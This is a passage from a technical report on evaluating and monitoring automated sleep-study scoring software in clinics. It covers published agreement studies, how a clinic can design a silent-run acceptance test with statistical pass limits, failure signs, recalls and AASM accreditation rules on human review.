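| All epochs | 83.7% | 81.5% |
| Wake | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| N1 | 45.4% | 30.8% |
| N2 | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| N3 | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| REM | 82.7% | 71.9% |

Overall agreement dropped by only two points, but agreement for REM dropped by 11. YASA labeled 22% of REM epochs as N2 on short nights, compared with 11% on normal nights. Many sleep-clinic patients sleep badly or briefly, so a test on full nights of good sleep would miss this error.

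Across all nights, agreement was 82.9%, just above the 82% that Chen and colleagues had set as acceptable on the basis of human agreement. That threshold could be too strict or too lenient. It may be too strict because the AASM quality program's 82.6% measures how often scorers chose the majority's stage, which is easier than matching one particular person. It may be too lenient because the participants were healthy young adults, whose sleep is the easiest to score. Choo and colleagues report that two experts agreed on only 78.3% of epochs in people with suspected sleep disorders, which is below the 82% threshold.

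The study also shows why group averages are a poor guide to one patient's report. The median REM latency was 72 minutes in the technician's scoring and 72.5 in YASA's, but the correlation between the two across nights was below 0.30. YASA's errors on individual nights were large and canceled out in the median. Good agreement on one night was also a weak predictor of agreement on the same person's next night, since lasting differences between people explained only about a quarter of the variation in agreement.

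The paper gives conflicting figures for how much N1 YASA scored. The table of sleep measures lists an average of 30 minutes a night for YASA and 13 for the technician, while the epoch counts work out to about 17 and 11 minutes. YASA scored too much N1 either way, but a researcher correcting for the bias wouldn't know whether to subtract 6 minutes or 17.

### Somnolyzer in children

The AASM program does not cover children, but a study by Boira and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence. At one hospital in Alicante, Spain, three lung specialists scored 75 children with suspected apnea without seeing one another's work or the output of Somnolyzer 4.0. The main measure was the respiratory disturbance index, which is closely related to the AHI. The correlation averaged 0.93 between pairs of humans and was 0.92 between the humans and Somnolyzer. The average difference between the humans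 and Somnolyzer was 0.05 events per hour.

Doctors grade apnea in children with cut-offs of 1, 5 and 10 events per hour, so errors that would be harmless in adults can change a child's diagnosis. The correlation and the spread of the values imply that individual differences ranged over roughly ±5 events per hour, both between Somnolyzer and human scorers and between pairs of human scorers. But Boira and colleagues report that using Somnolyzer changed the diagnosis in only two children and moved only three between mild and moderate apnea. Differences that large at every level of severity would have moved many more children, so the largest were probably in children with severe apnea, where they don't change the class.

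The results for sleep stages are harder to trust. Boira and colleagues compared nightly totals, in which errors on individual epochs can cancel out. The correlation between human scorers was highest for N1, at 0.93, although people usually find that stage the hardest to score. The amount of N1 varied widely between children, which inflates the correlation. For one scorer, the middle half ranged from about 18 to 100 minutes. Agreement on N1 and N2 was weaker in children aged 6 to 12 and weakest in the youngest. The study excluded children with narcolepsy, insomnia or movement disorders, and recordings with less than three hours of sleep. It is reasonable evidence for using Somnolyzer to count breathing events in children with suspected apnea, with a person checking the staging.

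### Why verdicts on similar software diverge

Some outside tests are no more neutral than a maker's own. In *Comparison of automated deep neural network against manual sleep stage scoring*, developers of a new network tested it against Somnolyzer on 104 clinical recordings. Their network matched the human scoring on 81.8% of epochs, compared with 77.1% for Somnolyzer. The developers had an interest in their network doing better, and it had probably learned from the same center's scoring, which would give it an advantage over a product trained elsewhere.

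| Software | Who ran the test | Recordings | Reference | Agreement on stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveband | Its maker | 38 adults with insomnia symptoms | Majority of three | 85.6% |
| STAGER | Its maker | 40 adults with suspected apnea, none severe | Majority of three | 83.8% |
| YASA | A university team | 483 nights from 75 healthy young adults | One technician | 82.9% |
| Somnolyzer | Developers of a rival network | 104 clinical recordings | Manual scoring | 77.1% |

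One would expect this order if the result depended on who ran the test, but also from the differences in references and patients, so the table can't show that the makers biased the results. The Sleep Revolution scorers' agreement with one person was about seven points lower than their agreement with the majority, so YASA's 82.9% may be a better result than STAGER's 83.8%.

Local scoring habits can produce an even larger difference. One possible example is *A comparative analysis of automatic and manual scoring methods in polysomnography* (Dölek and colleagues, 2025), a single-center study of patients with suspected sleep apnea. According to Penzel and Salanitro's editorial, two technologists in the study agreed closely with each other but unexpectedly poorly with the software. The editorial doesn't name the software or say how low the agreement was, so the study is a warning about what can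 happen in a clinic but no reason to avoid a particular product.

The software didn't necessarily fail just because two people agreed with each other and not with it, since colleagues at one center may share scoring habits. Penzel and Salanitro list differences in scoring practice as one possible cause of such disagreement. The others are small differences in electrode placement or signal quality that a person would tolerate, and patients or medications that were rare in the training data.

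Scorers from a second center can help separate these causes, as in the rescoring test described earlier. *Interrater sleep stage scoring reliability* (2021), by Cesari, Stefani and colleagues, compared the output of Stanford-STAGES, an earlier research program, with manual scoring from two European sleep centers.

The same result can pass or fail depending on the standard. Boira and colleagues summarize an early validation in which Somnolyzer agreed with human experts on 80% of epochs, while two experts agreed with each other on 77%. Somnolyzer would have failed the fixed 82% standard that Chen and colleagues used, but it passes if the standard is how often experts agree with each other on the same recordings. The second standard is fairer because it allows for patients whose recordings are hard to score.

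A published test is hard to apply to a clinic unless it names the software's version and settings. The early validation of Somnolyzer used the 1968 scoring rules, and Philips has since changed the program. Somnolyzer now also has an optional step that reclassifies the stages of non-REM sleep by fixed rules, so two hospitals with the same version could get different amounts of N2 and N3 if only one of them uses it.

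Finally, a test may be less independent than its design suggests. In the Istanbul study, both technologists worked without seeing Somnolyzer's output, according to the methods. Yet the program's staging figures are almost identical to the second technologist's, which is rare for independent scorings. Both have a median of 7.3% N3, compared with 13.1% for the first technologist. They also have the same highest share of N2 in any patient (96.8%), the same highest share of REM (40.7%), and the same range of sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep (37.1% to 97.4%).

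The match could come from a mix-up in compiling the data or from a technologist who started from the software's draft. Either way, the reference would partly consist of Somnolyzer's own results, because the team averaged the two human scorings. This would help explain why the software agreed with that average on total sleep time better than the humans agreed with each other. The breathing results don't show the same match, so the higher AHIs that Somnolyzer reported are probably a real difference. A buyer can check for such matches in a few minutes in any paper that prints the software's results beside each scorer's.

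## Accepting and monitoring the software in one clinic

Even a good independent test leaves out the buyer's amplifiers, technologists and patients. A clinic that has bought cleared software therefore needs to test it locally before using its results in patient reports, and to keep checking it afterwards. One example is a laboratory that records 20 patients a week and wants to use the software for adults with suspected apnea.

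### Checking what the software receives

Staff should rule out set-up mistakes before anyone scores a test night, because these mistakes can look like faults in the software. The AASM's *Standards for Accreditation* (2026) already requires accredited laboratories to record the channels that the AASM scoring manual recommends or accepts. But the software usually reads an export of the recording, which can differ from what the technologist sees on the screen.

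A staff member can test the channel setup by wearing the full set of sensors for ten minutes and closing their eyes, looking left and right, clenching their jaw, holding their breath and flexing each foot. A colleague then confirms that each action appears in the right channel in the autoscoring software. If eye movements are strongest in a channel labeled EEG, the channels have probably been swapped, which can sharply reduce the performance of a network like U-Sleep.

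The colleague also checks the export's sampling rate and filters against the maker's instructions. Beacon tested SleepStageML on recordings of 128 to 512 samples per second, so a clinic that exports at 100 would have no evidence that the software scores its recordings accurately.

Lights-off times need checking because staff often enter them by hand. Suppose a patient sleeps for 400 of the 480 minutes between lights off and lights on, a sleep efficiency of 83%. If the technologist marks lights off 40 minutes too early, the calculated efficiency falls to 400 ÷ 520 = 77% and the calculated time to fall asleep rises by 40 minutes, even if the software stages every epoch correctly.

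The software and the technologists must also use the same hypopnea rule. AASM requires a report to state which option the laboratory used wherever the manual allows a choice. Staff should record all the software's settings and its version number, because a later retest is comparable only if they match.

### A silent run on consecutive patients

In a silent run, the software scores every new recording, but the treating clinicians don't see the results, and the reports still come from manual scoring. The clinic includes consecutive patients because anyone choosing recordings will tend to choose clean ones. A recording that the software rejects counts as a failure.

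Two of the clinic's technologists each score all of the first 40 nights without seeing the software's output or each other's work. The clinic already needs one scoring of each night for the clinical report, so only the second adds work, which takes 60 to 80 hours at 1.5 to 2 hours a night.

The clinic then compares the software with each technologist, and the technologists with each other, on AHI class, total sleep time, REM and kappa. If the software does badly, the rescoring test described earlier can show whether local scoring habits are the reason.

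### Setting the pass limits first

The clinic should write down its pass limits before the first night, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards. Most technologists would fail an obvious limit of no more than 5% of nights with a wrong severity class.

In the Sleep Revolution study, two experts put a patient in the same class 76% of the time. If three such experts score each night and never choose three different classes, all three agree on 64% of nights, and one differs from the other two on the remaining 36% (the three pairs then agree on average 3 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.36 = 2.28 times per night, which is 3 × 0.76). Each expert therefore differs from the other two on 12% of nights. Software as good as a third expert would disagree with both technologists about that often, at least among patients as close to the cut-offs as those in the study.

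A 5% limit makes more sense for serious errors. One workable definition is that the software's AHI falls on the other side of 15 from both technologists' figures and is more than five events per hour from the nearer one. If the technologists find 11 and 13, a software figure of 19 is a serious error. A figure of 15.3 isn't, although a technologist should still review that night. These limits might suit the example clinic:

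| Measure | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Nights the software can't score | No more than 2 of 40 |
| Serious AHI errors | True rate below 5% |
| Average AHI difference, patients with an AHI of 5 to 30 | Within 3 events per hour |
| Average TST difference | Within 10 minutes |
| REM epochs that both technologists marked | Software finds at least 85% |
| Kappa with each technologist | No more than 0.05 below the technologists' kappa with each other |

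Forty nights are enough to judge the average differences. If TST differences have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the 95% margin of error on their average is 1.96 × 15 ÷ √40 = 4.6 minutes. If 20 of the patients have an AHI between 5 and 30 and their AHI differences have a standard deviation of 5, the margin is 2.2 events per hour. Software with no bias would almost always pass, and software with a bias of 6.4 events per hour, the average difference in the DeepRESP study, would almost always fail.

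### How many nights a 5% limit needs

Forty nights are far too few to confirm a low rate of serious errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 40 nights is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 5% when p is 7.2%. The usual shortcut estimates this rate as three divided by the number of nights, which gives 7.5%. The true rate could therefore be well above the limit even if none of the 40 nights has a serious error.

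With four serious errors in 40, the observed rate is 10% and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 24%, so the true rate could be below the 5% limit or almost five times the limit. With five errors the clinic can stop, because software with a true rate of 5% would make five or more errors in 40 less than 5% of the time.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the clinic needs one of these results:

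| Serious errors allowed | Nights needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% |

The 59-night test is shorter, but it would reject software with a true error rate of 2% more than two times in three. The 181-night test would reject such software much less often and takes about nine weeks at 20 patients a week. The clinic has to choose one row in advance, because starting with 59 nights and extending the test whenever an error appears gives bad software several chances to pass.

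The second technologist scores only the extra nights on which the software and the first technologist are far apart, because a night counts as a serious error only if the software is far from both technologists. These nights are mixed with some on which the software and the first technologist are close, so that the second technologist can't guess why a recording was included.

A 5% limit is still generous. The example clinic sees about 1,000 patients a year, so software that barely meets the limit could make serious errors on nearly 50 of them, and technologists would have to catch those errors in review.

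### Practical failures and their signs

Staff should also use the silent run to learn the signs of a failed night. No study has measured all of these signs, so the list below is based mostly on how the signals and the scoring rules work.

| Failure | How it shows in the output | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| EEG electrode comes off | Stages change abruptly at one time; long runs of wake or of one stage; low confidence | The raw trace at that time |
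| Airflow sensor slips | A long string of apneas with normal breathing effort and steady oxygen | The other airflow sensor |
| EEG and EOG swapped | Far too much or too little REM, often on every night from one bed | Channel names in the export |
| Wrong montage | N3 unusually low or high on every night from one bed or amplifier | Which electrodes each channel compares |
| Split night | One moderate AHI for a patient with severe apnea | The time the breathing support started |
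| Sedating drugs | More N2 and less N3 than expected | The medication list |
| Unsupported age | Often nothing unusual | Date of birth, before scoring |

On a split night, the technologist records the patient without treatment for the first few hours and then starts CPAP. Suppose the patient has 60 events in two hours of untreated sleep, an AHI of 30, and then 12 events in four hours of sleep with CPAP. Software that treats the night as one recording reports an AHI of 72 ÷ 6 = 12, which classifies severe apnea as mild. The CPAP machine also supplies its own airflow signal, which may not have been in the software's training data. The maker should state in the instructions whether the software supports split nights. Unless the instructions state that it does, the clinic should score those nights by hand.

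Benzodiazepines, a common class of sleeping pill, increase spindles and fast brain waves and shrink slow waves, so a fall in N3 may be a real effect of the drug rather than a scoring error. The only way to tell is to look at the raw EEG.

Age limits on automatic scoring are easy to miss because the product that includes it is often cleared for a wider age range. Innolitics reproduces the clearance of Sleepware G3, which covers adults and infants but limits automatic scoring to adults. Innolitics' *Hypnos (369054-200)* (2025) is tagged "Pediatric", although the product may score automatically only in adults. Innolitics notes that DeepRESP's clearance starts at age 22, so it doesn't cover a 19-year-old. The problem may not be obvious from the output, as when Baumert and colleagues ran an adult-trained network on children. The clinic should therefore use date of birth to exclude these patients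 from automatic scoring when it books the test.

### Recalls and incident reports

Official records describe several software changes that damaged sleep or EEG recordings. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Nox T3S Recorder* (2021) concerns a home recorder from Nox Medical whose firmware misread the device's position. This error could make the total sleep time, the AHI and the events per hour of recording wrong, presumably because the system uses body position to judge when the patient is in bed. Nox told the owners of 128 units in nine US states to stop using them until they were updated, and to reanalyze past studies in case a diagnosis had changed. FDA gave the cause as change control, meaning the maker's checks on modifications to a finished device.

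Natus Neurology had a similar problem with version 5.94 of its EEG program NicoletOne. After staff checked the electrode contacts, the test signal stayed in the trace and hid the brain waves. The FDA again attributed the problem to change control. Autoscoring software given such a recording would have assigned sleep stages based on the test signal.

This report covers one recall of a product with autoscoring. According to Health Canada, Philips Respironics recalled Sleepware G3 from version 4.0 onward in Canada because it hadn't obtained the right license for a significant software change. The notice describes no scoring error.

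Adverse-event reports add little. The FDA's *TPLC* database, which follows each type of device through its life on the market, has 12 reports for sleep recorders from 2021 to 2026. Most concern heat or electrical faults, and none concerns scoring.

None of these records describes autoscoring software that staged a patient wrongly or miscounted breathing events, but this is weak reassurance because the 12 reports cover recorders, not autoscoring software. Before signing a contract, a buyer should search for the software's own code, OLZ, and the product's name. Makers can also report malfunctions under OLZ in summaries instead of one by one, according to Innolitics' *Automatic Event Detection Software For Polysomnograph With Electroencephalograph*. A technologist who corrects a wrong stage has no reason to file a report, so even frequent scoring errors could go unreported. The clinic's own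 log of corrections is probably more informative.

### Monitoring after the start

Once technologists start correcting the software's draft, the clinic no longer gets an independent scoring of each night from routine work, so it has to arrange some separately. Accredited laboratories can build on their existing quarterly check, in which every scorer stages 200 consecutive epochs from each of three recordings and marks the events in them, and the laboratory compares the results with those of a board-certified specialist. AASM's *Inter-scorer Reliability (ISR) Fact Sheet* applies this check to anyone who scores even a single record and lets each laboratory set the minimum agreement.

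The clinic can run the software on the same epochs as an additional scorer. This takes almost no extra work, but it will reveal only a large drop in accuracy. By the earlier formula for clustered data, 600 epochs from three patients give about as much information as 55 independent ones, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The 200 epochs from each patient also cover only 100 minutes, which may include no REM sleep and can't give the AHI for the whole night.

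A better check is to pick one night in 20 at random and have a technologist score it from scratch before anyone opens the draft. The example clinic would collect 50 such nights a year, which would take 75 to 100 hours to score, and could apply its original pass limits to them. Technologists who correct the same program's drafts for years may come to score like it, so another center should score a few of these nights.

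Averages of the software's output can give an earlier warning. In the Parkinson's study, *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*, REM made up 15.8% of sleep on average, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points between patients. If the example clinic had similar figures, its monthly average over 80 patients would have a standard error of 7.6 ÷ √80 = 0.85 points. A monthly average more than three standard errors from 15.8%, or outside roughly 13.2% to 18.3%, would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The cause could still be a change in the patients, such as a new referral program for older people. Separate averages for each bed help because a faulty amplifier affects only one bed's average.

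Plotting the share of epochs that technologists change is also useful. A sudden rise probably means something has gone wrong with the signals or the software, while a fall toward zero may mean staff have stopped checking the automatic scoring. In a survey of laboratory supervisors reported in Sleep Review's *Autoscoring Software Developers Prove It*, the top concerns were staff relying too heavily on automatic results (3.83 on a 5-point scale) and less review of the raw data (3.71), ahead of the software performing worse than a human scorer (3.52).

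### Retesting after a change

The 40 double-scored nights from the silent run make a useful test set for later versions. Accredited laboratories must keep raw recordings, apart from the video, for at least five years, so the files should still be there. What the clinic can reuse depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to run | New human scoring |
|---|---|---|
| New software version or setting | The 40 stored nights, old version against new | Only if the results shift |
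| New amplifier, electrodes or export | New nights, because the stored ones came from the old equipment | Yes, about 40 nights |
| New edition of the scoring manual | The stored nights, with the software set to the new rules | Only the stages or events whose rules changed |
| New patient group | New nights from that group and matched controls | Yes, about 30 patients |

An update that the maker describes as minor should produce nearly the same hypnograms when it rescores the stored recordings. If eight of the 40 patients move to a different severity class, the clinic has a reason to keep the old version while it asks why, though online products may not allow this. Keeping the old version may also be safer for patients in the middle of treatment, because a change of version between two recordings can look like a change in the disease.

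### Accreditation rules on human review

AASM accreditation is voluntary, but it sets the clearest rules in the United States on who is responsible for a computer's scoring. Before anyone interprets a study, a credentialed technologist or a board-certified sleep specialist must verify and edit the computer's scoring. A board-certified specialist must then interpret the study or review the interpretation, and AASM's definition of interpretation includes looking at the raw data. Only a licensed medical provider may make the diagnosis. If a clinic sends its recordings to a scoring company, the company's scorers must meet the same standards, and the clinic must assess the company every year.

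A laboratory without board-certified interpretation can lose its accreditation immediately, but one that doesn't verify its computer scoring can receive a deadline to correct this, provided it fails no more than ten of these less serious standards. The current version of the standards took effect in June 2026, and 24x7's *AASM Updates Sleep Center Standard Require Electrical Safety Inspection Testing* reports that the only substantive change was to the rule on electrical inspections.

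AASM doesn't define how closely a technologist must review the software's scores. It requires a score for every epoch, but a laboratory could argue that the software supplies those scores and that a technologist who checks only the flagged epochs has verified them. A clinic that wants to work this way should ask AASM first. The standards don't require an acceptance test of the software, and the quarterly comparisons apply to people, not software, so a laboratory could meet every rule without ever measuring how well its software performs.

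The AASM's position statement, *Artificial intelligence in sleep medicine* (Oks, Sachdeva and Davenport, 2025), goes further than the AASM's rules. It says the field must ensure "ongoing accuracy after implementation", and its abstract says AI must be a partner to clinicians' oversight, not a replacement for it. The statement is not binding, but a clinic that did no monitoring would find that awkward to explain after a misdiagnosis.

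### Whether to fine-tune on local data

If a clinic is unhappy with its results, retraining the software on its own scored nights will probably help only a little, as it did at the Danish clinic in the Parkinson's study.

If the clinic retrains the network on its 40 test nights, it needs another 40 for testing, and scoring those a second time takes another 60 to 80 hours. The retrained network is also no longer the version that FDA cleared or AASM certified, so the clinic takes on work that the maker would otherwise do, including analyzing what could go wrong. Each time the maker releases an update, the clinic must either skip it or repeat the retraining and testing.

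If the software has a consistent bias, such as scoring too few arousals, asking the maker to adjust a threshold takes less work, but the adjusted software also needs a retest on new nights.

Penzel and Salanitro suggest federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging only model updates, so recordings never leave the building. In a trial they took part in, a network trained this way on one dataset of insomnia patients and another of apnea patients did about as well as one trained on the pooled data. If a software maker ran such a scheme, it could train its model on a clinic's patients and still be responsible for validating each version. Every clinic would still have to rerun its stored nights through each new version.

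Local training makes most sense when the software fails on a group that the clinic sees often and no cleared product covers. Fine-tuning on Parkinson's patients helped at the hospitals where those patients were recorded. Such training is better run as research, with technologists scoring the recordings by hand for patients' reports until the new model has passed its own silent run.
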